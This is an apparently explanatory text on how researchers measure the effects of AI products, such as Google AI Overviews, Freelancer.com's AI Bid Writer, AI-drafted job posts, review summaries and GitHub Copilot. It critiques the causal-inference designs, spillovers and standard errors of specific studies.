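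Researchers can look for an effect on Wikipedia because its page views are public, but the data for each article are broken down by language edition, not by the reader's country. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, therefore treated English Wikipedia as the edition with AI Overviews. They compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese until 14 August 2024, the day before Google expanded the feature. They left out Spanish because its readers are spread across the United States, Spain and Mexico. They concluded that AI Overviews had cut daily views of the English articles by about 15%, and other researchers soon quoted the figure.

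The averages behind it show how much depends on the comparison:

| Edition | Daily views per article before 22 March | Daily views per article afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |

Traffic fell in every edition, and by a larger percentage in Hindi and Indonesian than in English, although readers of the Hindi and Indonesian editions mostly had no AI Overviews. The 15% estimate comes from subtracting the average loss in the other editions, about 21 views a day, from the 242 views a day that English articles lost. The difference is about 221 views, or 15% of 1,458.

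This assumes that without AI Overviews, an English article with 1,458 daily views would have lost the same 21 views as a foreign-language article with about 150. If we assume equal percentage losses instead, the estimated effect is much smaller. The four other editions together lost about 13.5% of their views. At that rate, the English article would have fallen to about 1,261 views, and the actual figure of 1,216 is 3.6% lower. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran a regression on this assumption and estimated a 3.5% drop. Another percentage-based version, which gives more weight to popular articles, estimated 8.1%.

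They had reasons to prefer subtracting views. Advertising income depends on the number of views, and regressions on logarithms can give misleading results when the groups differ greatly in size. But their own figures suggest that traffic was shrinking across Wikipedia, and a large edition and a small one would more plausibly shrink by similar percentages than by the same number of views.

The data contain other warning signs:

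- English was already losing its lead before the feature arrived, by about 0.5 views per article each day. This drift was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treated it as no evidence of a problem. But the midpoints of the two periods are 146 days apart, so the drift would add up to about 73 views, a third of the estimated effect.
- The effect appeared too early. When they left out the test period, the estimate rose only from 221 to 244 views. This implies a fall of about 180 views a day during the test, three quarters of the later effect, when Google was showing summaries for only some searches by some Americans.
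- An event study that measured each day from a single reference day gave an average fall of 58 views, or about 4%.

The published margin of error does not reflect these problems. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan clustered standard errors by article and by date, and the resulting 95% interval runs from about 13% to 17%. But only one edition had the feature, so a lasting event that affected all of English Wikipedia would look the same as an effect of AI Overviews.

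### Language as a stand-in for country

The answer also depends on which languages serve as the comparison. Working in percentages and taking one edition at a time, the averages above imply these effects on English:

| Comparison edition | Implied effect on views of English articles |
|---|---|
| Japanese | −9% |
| Portuguese | −8% |
| Indonesian | +14% |
| Hindi | +35% |

These figures are rough because each edition covers a different selection of the English articles. Each comparison assumes that English would otherwise have changed as the other language did, and at most one of these estimates can be right. The comparisons with Japanese and Portuguese give similar results, which makes a fall of 8 or 9% more believable than a rise of 35%, but that is a judgement about the languages, which the data can't prove.

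The outcome measure is also broader than necessary. AI Overviews affect Wikipedia mainly through search, which accounts for 70 to 80% of the site's incoming traffic, according to industry estimates. Counting only visits from search engines would give a cleaner test, because views from people who follow links inside Wikipedia or type its address are mostly noise.

Using language as a stand-in for country also dilutes the effect. People worldwide read the English edition, and readers in India or Nigeria had no AI Overviews when Americans first got them. The fall among American readers must therefore be larger than the average for the edition, which is why Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe their result as a conservative lower bound. But a poor comparison group can exaggerate the effect, so the true effect may still be smaller than 15%.

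### An experiment with individual users

Randomly assigning individual users avoids the problem of choosing a language. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and most participants did not notice. A control group saw Google as usual.

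Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people with the summary clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average, and people without it clicked on 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. On searches that did not produce a summary, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The number of searches did not change either, so total visits to websites fell. Participants without the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a revised version in June put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

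The experiment gives a rough test of the Wikipedia estimate. If summaries appear on 42% of American searches and cut clicks by 38% on those searches, Americans' search visits to Wikipedia should fall by

0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 16%.

The fall for the whole English edition should be smaller, because many readers live outside the United States and many views don't start with a search. If 40% of traffic were American, for example, search visits would fall by about 6% and all visits by about 5%. All views would fall by 15% only if almost every reader were American and almost every view came from a search. The percentage-based estimates of 3.5% and 8.1% are easier to reconcile with the experiment.

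This is only a rough check, because it assumes that searches leading to Wikipedia are typical. The share of searches with a summary also varies widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found a summary on only 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending searches are often names and news events, whereas Agarwal and Sen recorded what people typed. Using 13.7% instead of 42% reduces the 6% fall in search visits in the example to about 2%. The share may also have been different in 2024, when the feature was new.

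The experiment covered only people who browse on desktop computers with Chrome and take paid surveys, so it provides no evidence about searches on phones. It also removed a feature that participants had been able to use for well over a year, and people used to summaries may search differently from people who have never seen one. It could not show how websites respond when all their visitors have summaries. The extension sent all of a third group's searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Many people in that group left the study or tried to get round the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the large fall in clicks among those who stayed as only suggestive.

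### More comments on Reddit

Some websites may not lose visits even if total clicks fall. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied 105,012 discussion communities on Reddit, using data from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's ordinary results include Reddit's adult communities, but its policies bar sexually explicit material from AI Overviews, so the adult communities served as the control group for all the others.

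After 15 August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. The gains were more than twice as large in communities where people share opinions and experiences as in fact-based ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can fully answer a factual question, so nobody needs to visit the source, but can only make people aware of a discussion. After Google launched AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions, most of the extra gain in the experience-based communities disappeared.

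Because of the content rule, the comparison doesn't need one country or language to stand in for another, but its start date still depends on the country-by-country rollout. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 August because the expansion to six more countries that day brought the feature to most of Reddit's users. American users had had it since May, so the "before" period includes three months of full access in the United States. If AI Overviews raised commenting from the start, the estimate is too low.

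The control group could bias the estimate either way. Adult communities differ from cooking or personal finance forums in who visits them and why, and a new age-verification law or a change in Reddit's rules could affect only them. Some people also use both kinds of community. Someone who starts commenting on a travel forum after finding it through a summary may spend less time in adult communities. That shift would count as both a gain for the treated group and a loss for the control group, so the 12% could partly reflect comments that moved within Reddit.

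Zhang and colleagues also measured a different outcome from the other search studies: they counted comments, which only a minority of visitors write, while Agarwal and Sen counted clicks and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted page views. Reddit could have lost many visitors who wanted a quick answer and still gained some who wanted a conversation. Its advertising income depends on both groups, and the public comment data can't show whether total visits rose or fell.

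## Features limited to some accounts or products: freelance work and reviews

Google's content rules, not users, decided which Reddit communities AI Overviews could cover, whereas Freelancer.com users could pay for access to an AI feature. The site connects employers who want to outsource a small job, such as a website repair, with freelancers around the world, who bid a price and write a short cover letter for each job they want. On 19 April 2023 the site launched the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile at one click. Only freelancers on the Plus plan, at $8.95 a month, or a higher plan could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which letters came from the tool.

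In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,000 jobs in programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They asked whether the tool helped the freelancers who had it, and what happened to the market once so many applicants could send a tailored letter without effort.

They measured tailoring by scoring each letter from 0 to 1 on how closely its distinctive words matched those of the job post. For a job to add a scrolling section to a website, one of the tool's letters scored 0.54, while a stock letter promising "24/7 communication" scored 0.001. A letter that merely repeats the job post also scores well, but before the launch, among bids for the same job, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher was 17% more likely to win.

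### Who pays for a plan

The study did not have a serious problem with users subscribing just to get the tool. Freelancer.com did not announce it beforehand, and the main attraction of the Plus plan was its 100 bids a month, compared with 50 on the cheaper Basic plan and 6 for free users. Purchases and renewals of the eligible plans stayed stable around the launch.

But people who pay for 100 bids a month differ from people who don't, as the averages before the launch show:

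| | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 14,395 | 3,853 |
| Weeks with at least one bid | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Bids per active week | 2.1 | 19.2 |
| Reputation score | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tailoring score | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| Bids that led to a callback | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Bids that won the job | 0.8% | 1.3% |

(A callback is a private chat that the employer starts with a bidder. The site calculates the reputation score from past jobs and reviews.)

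Difference-in-differences removes lasting gaps like these, but the estimate could still be biased if another change that spring affected professionals who send 19 bids a week differently from those who bid occasionally.

Cui, Dias and Ye also left out 5,440 freelancers whose access changed during the study. This avoids crediting the tool with the success of people who upgraded because their business was picking up. But these freelancers had sent 2 million bids, more than a third of the total. The study also leaves out anyone who cancelled the plan because the tool brought no work and anyone who stopped bidding after the launch, which could make the tool look better than it was.

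### GPT-4 arrived five weeks earlier

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it cost $20 a month. Freelancers who already paid for a plan were perhaps more likely to pay for GPT-4 as well, so any gap that opened between the two groups that spring could have come from either tool. Cui, Dias and Ye deal with this by adding a term to the two-way fixed effects regression:

outcome = freelancer constant + month constant + β × (access, after 19 April) + θ × (access, after 14 March) + controls + error

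The coefficient θ measures any gap that opened between the groups after GPT-4's release, and β measures any further change after the AI Bid Writer's release, so the baseline for β is the five weeks between the two releases. Adding the θ term lowered the estimated effect of access on callbacks from 0.78 to 0.38 percentage points.

The method assumes that GPT-4's effect on the gap between the groups had settled within a month, which is a strong assumption about a new product that people were still discovering. If GPT-4 widened the gap in callbacks by 0.4 points by April and by another 0.2 points over the summer, the regression would attribute the later 0.2 points to the AI Bid Writer. That is about half of the tool's estimated effect.

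The assumption is easier to accept for the letters themselves. Members' tailoring scores rose in the first month after the launch and stayed up, whereas slow adoption of a chatbot would produce a gradual rise. Using Rambachan and Roth's method, Cui, Dias and Ye also found that the first-month effect on tailoring remained significant even if the groups diverged by 1.38 times as much as they ever had before the launch. The figure was 1.67 when they used only the weeks after GPT-4 as the baseline. The callback result failed both versions of the test.

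ChatGPT was already free when the data began, so freelancers without the AI Bid Writer could paste a job post into a chatbot, much as Australians used chatbots for petitions before Change.org gave them its own tool. The study therefore measures the effect of having a convenient AI tool inside the site.

### Better letters, few extra callbacks

Access raised the tailoring score by 0.021, or 19% of members' earlier average. Members used the tool for about a fifth of their bids, and the estimated effect of using it is 0.18. Freelancers who had written generic letters improved most, while those who had scored one standard deviation above average gained about half the usual amount.

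Access to the feature raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, and using it raised the chance by 3.22 points. Both estimates are significant at the 5% level, but Cui, Dias and Ye call the result only suggestive. The monthly estimates were positive for the first two months, but the confidence intervals for most months include zero. The estimated effect of use is less reliable because it multiplies any error in the estimated effect of access by about 8.5.

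The lack of a clear gain fits other evidence. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. On Freelancer.com, freelancers sent more than 75% of AI-drafted letters within a minute of requesting the draft. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer on an AI draft, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. This difference is large, but the extra time may not have caused all of it, because freelancers probably spend more time on jobs that suit them.

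### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

A spillover occurs when one unit's access affects units without access. Spillovers are hard to avoid when people compete for a fixed number of prizes. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, and employers will call back ten of them. Without AI, everyone has a 10% chance. Now 50 of them get an AI tool, and employers prefer the AI letters. Six of the 50 users get a callback (12%), and so do four of the 50 others (8%). Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 4 points, yet employers still make only ten callbacks. Users gained 2 points relative to their chances without AI, and the others lost 2. If everyone gets the tool, each applicant's chance returns to 10%.

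Random assignment would not help. A lottery makes the groups alike beforehand, but the people without the tool still compete with those who have it. In this example an AI letter is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary one to get a callback. If we keep that ratio and the ten callbacks, we can calculate what happens as the tool spreads:

| Share of applicants with the tool | Callback rate with the tool | Callback rate without it | Measured effect | Total callbacks |
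|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 10.0% | | 10 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8 points | 10 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 points | 10 |
| 90% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.4 points | 10 |
| 100% | 10.0% | | | 10 |

The measured effect is useful to an individual applicant. When half the applicants have the tool, buying it raises an applicant's callback rate from 8% to 12%. But a platform that multiplies this 4-point gain by the number of applicants will predict extra callbacks that don't happen.

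The same arithmetic can be applied to Freelancer.com, where members with access sent about 85% of all bids. If the tool only moved callbacks from one bidder to another, the members' gain and the other freelancers' loss must cancel:

0.85 × gain = 0.15 × loss, and gain + loss = 0.38 points

If the tool did not change the total number of chats, members gained 0.06 points and everyone else lost 0.32 points. Most of the measured effect would then be harm to freelancers who did not pay for the plan, and members would have hardly benefited compared with a market without the tool. The true split depends on whether tailored letters led employers to start more chats overall. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the share of jobs with at least one interview, but that share would stay the same if an employer talked to three people instead of two.

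They acknowledge that the estimate equals the benefit of having the tool in the market as it was after the launch, plus any difference in how the changed market affected the two groups. They argue that this difference is probably small because both groups wrote similar letters and had similar callback rates before the launch.

Spillovers also complicate randomised trials of similar tools. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton report on a trial with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Those given software that corrected their résumés, but did not write text for them, were 8% more likely to be hired, at 10% higher wages. If half the applicants had the software and the number of hires was fixed, a gain of about 4% for them and a loss of about 4% for the others would produce the same 8% gap. But the researchers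 found no sign that employers were less satisfied, and they argue that clearer writing helps employers judge applicants. If so, employers may also have made more or better matches.

### Measuring a whole market

One remedy is to randomise markets instead of people. A site could give the tool to every applicant in ten job categories and to nobody in ten others, then compare total callbacks. In the example above, both groups would average 10% and researchers would correctly find no effect. The categories must share few applicants, or competition in one will affect callbacks in another.

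This remedy greatly reduces the number of units. Suppose callback rates differ between categories by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to the tool. The standard error of the comparison is

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.9 points.

The study could reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more, even with millions of bids. Data from before the launch can reduce the noise if differences between categories are stable.

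Researchers can also vary the share of people who get the tool. The site might give it to 10% of applicants in some categories and 90% in others, choosing both the categories and the people by lottery. In the table above, applicants without the tool get callbacks 9.5% of the time when few rivals have it and 6.9% when most do. Nobody in either group has the tool, so the 2.6-point difference is due to spillovers alone. With this design, researchers can measure both the benefit to people who have the tool and the harm to others, but they need enough categories to average out the differences between them.

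Freelancer.com launched its tool in every category on the same day, so no part of the site can serve as a comparison group. Researchers can still compare the whole market before and after the launch, or build a mathematical model of it.

### Cover letters became less useful to employers

Before the launch, a letter that scored 0.1 higher on tailoring had a 0.37-point higher chance of a callback. Afterwards the advantage was 0.18 points, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared altogether. Cui, Dias and Ye give two reasons to think that employers had become sceptical of polished letters in general:

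- The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it.
- It weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before the launch, and by 29% among the rest. Experienced employers knew what applications used to look like.

Employers relied more on freelancers' records instead, and the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a finished project did not visibly change, and neither did the prices that freelancers asked or received.

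These comparisons cover the whole site before and after the launch, when general chatbots were also spreading. Some of the letters written without the AI Bid Writer probably came from ChatGPT. The tool is a likely cause of the fall, because the fall began in the first month after the launch and one version of the analysis allows for a separate change when GPT-4 came out. But the comparisons can't show how much of the 52% would have happened anyway.

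The reputation result is also hard to interpret because members had much higher reputation scores than other freelancers. If the tool brought members more callbacks, reputation would appear to matter more even if employers judged people exactly as before. Conversely, if employers started to put more weight on reputation, members would have gained callbacks even without using the tool. Multiplying the shift in weight (0.013) by the gap in reputation (0.18) gives about 0.23 percentage points, more than half of the 0.38-point effect of access. This estimate is rough, partly because the shift is measured over a longer period that includes the arrival of GPT-4, but it weakens the argument that market-wide changes affected both groups about equally.

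### A model of the same market

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site with a model. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250 each, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each letter on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job post. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Better letters also predicted that the freelancer would finish the job, which gave employers good reason to value them. After ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay far less for a good letter, and such letters no longer predicted finished jobs.

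In the model, letters are a costly signal of ability. Able freelancers find it easier to write a tailored letter, so they put more effort into it. Employers can't see ability, but they learn that good letters tend to come from able people. Galdin and Silbert used only data from before ChatGPT to estimate how much employers valued ability, what the work cost freelancers and how the two were related. They then simulated the market without letters, as if AI had made them worthless, and kept everything else the same.

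| | Change in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Hiring of freelancers in the top fifth of ability | −19% |
| Hiring of freelancers in the bottom fifth of ability | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | up by less than 1% |
| Total benefit | −1% |

Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when employers choose by price. Those with high costs lose the most, and employers hire them 24% less often. Employers are about as well off as before because they hire weaker workers but pay less.

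Cui, Dias and Ye's finding of no change in hiring or wages does not necessarily contradict the simulation, because the two studies cover different situations. In the simulation, letters become useless for everyone, whereas by September 2023 freelancers had used the AI Bid Writer for only 16.8% of letters, and tailoring still had about half its former influence on callbacks. A 1.5% fall in hiring would also be easy to miss on a graph. The largest simulated effect is on who gets hired. Weaker workers could be hired in the same numbers at the same wages, and Cui, Dias and Ye had no measure of ability to detect this.

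The two studies disagree about whether reputation can replace cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that past reviews partly made up for the loss, which would explain why hiring held steady. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible traits such as reputation account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers who rely on them learn little about how able a freelancer is. That figure depends on their model, which infers ability from the time freelancers spend on an application and the price they ask. The model also leaves out new ways employers could respond, such as longer interviews or paid trials. *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, mentions a paid trial of the first tenth of a job as an option.

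Data from after ChatGPT's release only partly support the simulation. The average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's data fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, but freelancers' bids fell by a similar percentage overall. The lowest bidder won 24% of filled jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards. If the market had come to rely more on price, that share should have risen, though each job also attracted more than twice as many applications after the release, which makes it harder for any one bid to win.

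### When employers use AI to write job posts

Between June and July 2023, another large online labour market randomly offered some new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. The trial covered 181,962 employers, and 75% of those offered a draft accepted it (Wiles and Horton 2024, *More, but Worse*). According to updated figures in Wiles and Horton (2025), *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, employers with the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to publish a job, but they made no more hires than employers without it.

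MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire when employers had AI. Combined with the 19% rise in jobs published, this implies almost no change in total hires, because 1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01. For example, if 1,000 employers without AI publish 300 jobs and fill 30, then 1,000 employers with AI publish 357 jobs and still fill about 30.

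The 57 extra posts may have come from employers who were only curious about who would apply, and they would explain the whole fall if none of them led to a hire. Wiles and Horton think that jobs employers would have posted anyway also became less likely to lead to a hire, since some of the extra posts surely led to hires. In their account, AI drafts replaced the effort employers used to put into describing the job. The drafts asked for general qualities where an employer might have specified four years of experience with a particular programming language. The posts in the treatment group were also more alike.

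The posts with AI help attracted 106,565 extra applications but led to no extra hires, according to the 2024 draft. Jobseekers had also treated a long, detailed post as a sign of a serious employer, but with AI, the employers who spent the least time on their posts attracted more applicants. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to jobseekers per post was six times the value of the time that employers saved, a loss that would not appear in a study of employers' time alone.

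The site randomised employers, but both groups drew on the same jobseekers. Jobseekers who applied to AI-written posts had less time to apply to posts from the control group. Control employers may therefore have received fewer applications and made fewer hires than they would have without the trial, which would make the tool look better than it was. The trial also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. Newer models may write more specific posts, but they could not make employers more serious about hiring. Wiles suggests that sites charge a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, for each AI-written post.

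### Review summaries and the platform's choice of products

Online shops and hotel sites use AI to summarise customer reviews, and the platform usually decides which products get a summary. Amazon, for example, started with some products in 2023. This selection makes it hard to measure a summary's effect on sales, because a summary needs reviews, and a product has many reviews because many people bought it.

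Suppose a shop summarises reviews only for products with at least 50 of them. A kettle sells 100 units in March, reaches 50 reviews in April and sells 130 units in May. Over the same period, sales of similar kettles with fewer reviews rise from 100 to 105, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 25 units. But the kettle reached 50 reviews because its sales were already climbing. If they would have reached 125 without the summary, the true effect is only 5 units. Picking products whose sales are already rising therefore makes the feature look better than it is, just as picking teams after a bad month does.

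If a platform shows an AI feature only on products with at least 50 reviews, a researcher can avoid much of the bias in comparing products with and without it by using review counts from launch day. Products with 50 to 54 reviews should be much like those with 45 to 49, and sellers could not have aimed for an unannounced cut-off. The comparison works for only a short time, because products just below the cut-off soon cross it. If the platform also picks products by popularity or by how trustworthy their reviews look, comparing products on either side of the review cut-off isn't enough.

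Fake reviews make the selection bias worse. An AI summary might prominently repeat praise from fake reviews, which would help dishonest sellers. But a platform may withhold summaries from products with suspected fake reviews. In that case, comparing products with and without summaries would partly compare honest sellers with sellers suspected of cheating. Researchers would need to know how the platform screens products and to identify fake reviews using only reviews written before the launch.

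The platform could instead show summaries to randomly chosen shoppers. This solves the selection problem for purchases because both groups see the same products. It does not work for later reviews, since shoppers from both groups post on the same page and read each other's reviews. To measure the effect on later reviews, the platform has to randomise which products get summaries, but then spillovers return. If a summary persuades someone to buy one kettle instead of another without a summary, the comparison counts both the first kettle's gain and the second's loss as part of the summary's effect, even though the shop would have made a sale anyway.

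General chatbots also change the reviews that the summaries are based on. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examined company reviews around the release of new language models and cuts in their prices. Average ratings dipped, most clearly after three to five days, and then recovered. Companies also received several reviews in one day more often, and this peaked after about three days. The study's explanation is that businesses switched from using AI to praise themselves to using it to attack competitors.

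A new model reaches everyone on the same day, so this design has no group without access. Using several release dates helps, but ratings could also dip because a better chatbot makes it easier for unhappy customers to write complaints. Researchers can't distinguish real complaints from attacks by rivals using ratings alone. If a site launches its summaries in the same week as a major model release, a change in ratings could come from either.

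## Coding tools: access decided by the tool's maker

Freelancers could buy a plan that included the AI Bid Writer, but the makers of coding tools have sometimes set access rules that developers could do little about. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, gave maintainers of popular projects free access to its assistant, Copilot. Copilot also supported only some programming languages. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, changed the default mode for its customers.

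The two Copilot studies are now dated because they cover 2021 to 2024, when Copilot was mostly the autocomplete tool that Microsoft and Accenture tested. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that autocomplete raised developers' commits (saved changes to a project's code) by 40%, and that the cumulative effect reached 180% with agents that work on their own.

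### Free Copilot for maintainers near a cut-off

Maintainers look after open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They write code, answer bug reports and review changes that strangers propose. When GitHub opened Copilot to the public on 21 June 2022, it charged $10 a month but gave a free year to maintainers whose projects ranked high enough on an internal list. It kept the criteria and the cut-off secret, and maintainers found out whether they qualified only when they applied.

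Regression discontinuity, the method for rules like this one, compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, such as the products with slightly more and slightly fewer than 50 reviews. Projects ranked just inside and just outside GitHub's cut-off should be about equally popular, whereas running the most popular project is a very different job from running number 5,000.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, gave each developer the rank of their best-placed project, counted in places from the cut-off. They then fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side:

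outcome = β₀ + β₁ × inside + β₂ × rank + β₃ × inside × rank + error

"Inside" is 1 for developers who qualify and 0 for the rest. The lines allow for gradual change with rank, and β₁ is the gap between them at the cut-off. This gap is the effect of access if nothing else changes abruptly at that point and nobody can push their own project across it. Secrecy makes such manipulation unlikely, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no unusual crowding of developers just inside the cut-off. It is harder for outsiders to check whether anything else changes there, because only GitHub knows how it drew up the list. Two of the five authors worked for Microsoft and GitHub.

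The study covers 50,032 top maintainers who had not used Copilot before its public launch. The estimates use data from July 2022 to July 2023 on those within 100 places of the cut-off. The uptake figures cover 4,268 people.

| | Just outside the cut-off | Jump at the cut-off | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used Copilot | 10.0% | +6.1 points | 2.3 |
| Days of use in the year | 2.1 | +6.9 | 1.6 |
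| Coding as a share of public activity | 43.4% | +5.4 points | 0.2 |
| Project management as a share of public activity | 40.2% | −10.0 points | 0.2 |

Project management here includes handling bug reports and reviewing other people's pull requests. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that developers with Copilot needed less help from others and could spend more time on their own code. Coding share rose by 11.2 points among people who had joined GitHub more recently, compared with 2.5 points among longer-standing members.

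### Effects too large for the number of users

The estimated shift is hard to square with how few people used the tool. Only about 16% of the developers just inside the cut-off ever opened Copilot that year (10.0 + 6.1). If Copilot changed only its users' work, the 10-point average fall in project management implies a fall among users of

10.0 ÷ 0.161 ≈ 62 points.

The average maintainer initially spent only 40% of their activity on project management. Another result has the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that access cut the number of people a developer worked with by 17, from a baseline of 22, a fall of 79% in a group where five out of six people never used Copilot. A colleague's use of the tool on the same project might lighten a maintainer's load a little, but hardly by that much.

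Maintainers on the two sides of the cut-off probably differed in some other way. If the groups were alike, adjusting for traits such as account age and number of followers should barely change the coding estimate, but it lowered the estimate from 5.4 points to 4.1. The exclusion of people who had tested Copilot may be part of the reason. According to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), which cites interviews with Microsoft employees, GitHub restricted the test version to its own and Microsoft's staff and to maintainers of popular projects who volunteered. Hoffmann and colleagues say that anyone could get it. If GitHub did favour popular projects, excluding the testers may have removed more keen developers from one side of the cut-off than from the other.

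The standard errors of 0.2 points are also too small. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate each developer's coding share cumulatively, so it changes little from week to week, yet their regression treats 269,546 weekly records as if each brought new information. In their uptake estimates, for example, the rise in Copilot use is about 4 times its standard error when each developer counts once, and almost 16 times when each week counts separately. Maintainers of the same project can also share a rank, so even counting each developer once may overstate the precision.

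The effect on coding shrank from a peak of 10% of the baseline to about 2.5% in the second year, and the effect on project management shrank from 27% to about 8%. GitHub reviewed eligibility after a year, and employers could buy Copilot for their staff from February 2023, so the gap in use between the two sides of the eligibility cutoff may have narrowed. The data cover only public projects, and about 45% of Copilot use came in weeks when the developer had no public activity. A developer who moved some coding from private to public projects would therefore appear to have changed the mix of their work even if the overall mix had stayed the same.

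The direction of the result is plausible, since a tool that speeds up coding should lead people to code more. Its size is too unreliable to use in any calculation. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* also reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about experienced developers, reporting that Copilot increased their maintenance burden.

### Python with Copilot, R without

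GitHub also limited Copilot by programming language. When Copilot became available in common code editors in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, although both are popular for data analysis. The model behind Copilot could write R. GitHub left R out because of doubts about selling corporate licences and providing customer support, according to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024). Those reasons had little to do with how R's volunteer community was doing.

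Yeverechyahu and colleagues paired 1,187 popular Python packages, which are add-ons that volunteers write for the language, with R packages that had been about as active before the launch. They followed both groups until the end of 2022, when ChatGPT made an assistant available to everyone. They also compared the same Python packages in 2020 to 2022 with a control period, 2016 to 2018. The table shows the extra commits per package per quarter, with standard errors in brackets and the rise as a percentage of the earlier average of about 17.

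| Method | Python compared with R | Python compared with its own past |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way regression | 6.8 (0.9), +40% | 4.6 (1.6), +27% |
| Same, only packages with complete data | 5.5 (0.9), +32% | 4.3 (1.9), +25% |
| Synthetic control with difference-in-differences | 4.9 (0.9), +28% | 3.4 (1.7), +20% |

Copilot became available for all the Python packages on the same date, so the two-way regression doesn't use already treated packages as controls for newly treated ones. The number of new package versions rose by 10 to 13%, less than the number of commits did.

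Yeverechyahu and colleagues conclude that Copilot favoured upkeep over new features. Commits that added no new function rose by 6.0 per quarter, and those that added one rose by 0.8. When they had a language model sort commits by their descriptions, maintenance rose by 2.3 and development of new code by 1.5. But upkeep was more common in the first place. Dividing each rise by the average number of such commits in the sample gives a rough percentage:

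| | Upkeep | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by whether the commit adds a function | +45% | +32% |
| Sorted by the commit's description | +36% | +46% |

The two ways of sorting now give different results. In regressions on logarithms, upkeep increases more under both, but many packages have few or no commits in a quarter, and logarithms are awkward for such small counts. It is safer to conclude that both kinds of work increased than that Copilot shifted volunteers towards upkeep.

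### Whether two languages share a trend

The comparison assumes that without Copilot, Python and R packages would have gained or lost the same number of commits. Their activity followed similar paths in the two years before the launch, but this is weaker support for the assumption because Yeverechyahu and colleagues chose R packages with similar activity in that period. The Python packages came from a list of the 2,000 most popular, and the R packages from the whole public archive. If R packages are usually less active, those that matched popular Python packages did so partly because they were unusually active at the time. They would have slowed down afterwards anyway, which would make Copilot's effect look larger.

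Comparing Python with its own past avoids this problem and gives lower estimates, but it assumes that 2020 to 2022 would otherwise have followed the pattern of 2016 to 2018. Yeverechyahu and colleagues left out the months around the start of 2016 because a new version of Python and Google's release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, caused a burst of activity. Python, the main language for AI, may well have had another burst of its own in 2022.

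To test whether an AI boom explained the whole pattern, Yeverechyahu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,373 pairs of packages in Rust, which Copilot supported, and Haskell, which it did not. They found the same pattern, which counts against that explanation. But Rust is a much younger language than Haskell and was still gaining users.

The published standard errors are clustered by package, but GitHub decided access by language. With two supported languages and two unsupported ones, these standard errors are too small, for the same reason they would be if a feature opened in two of four countries.

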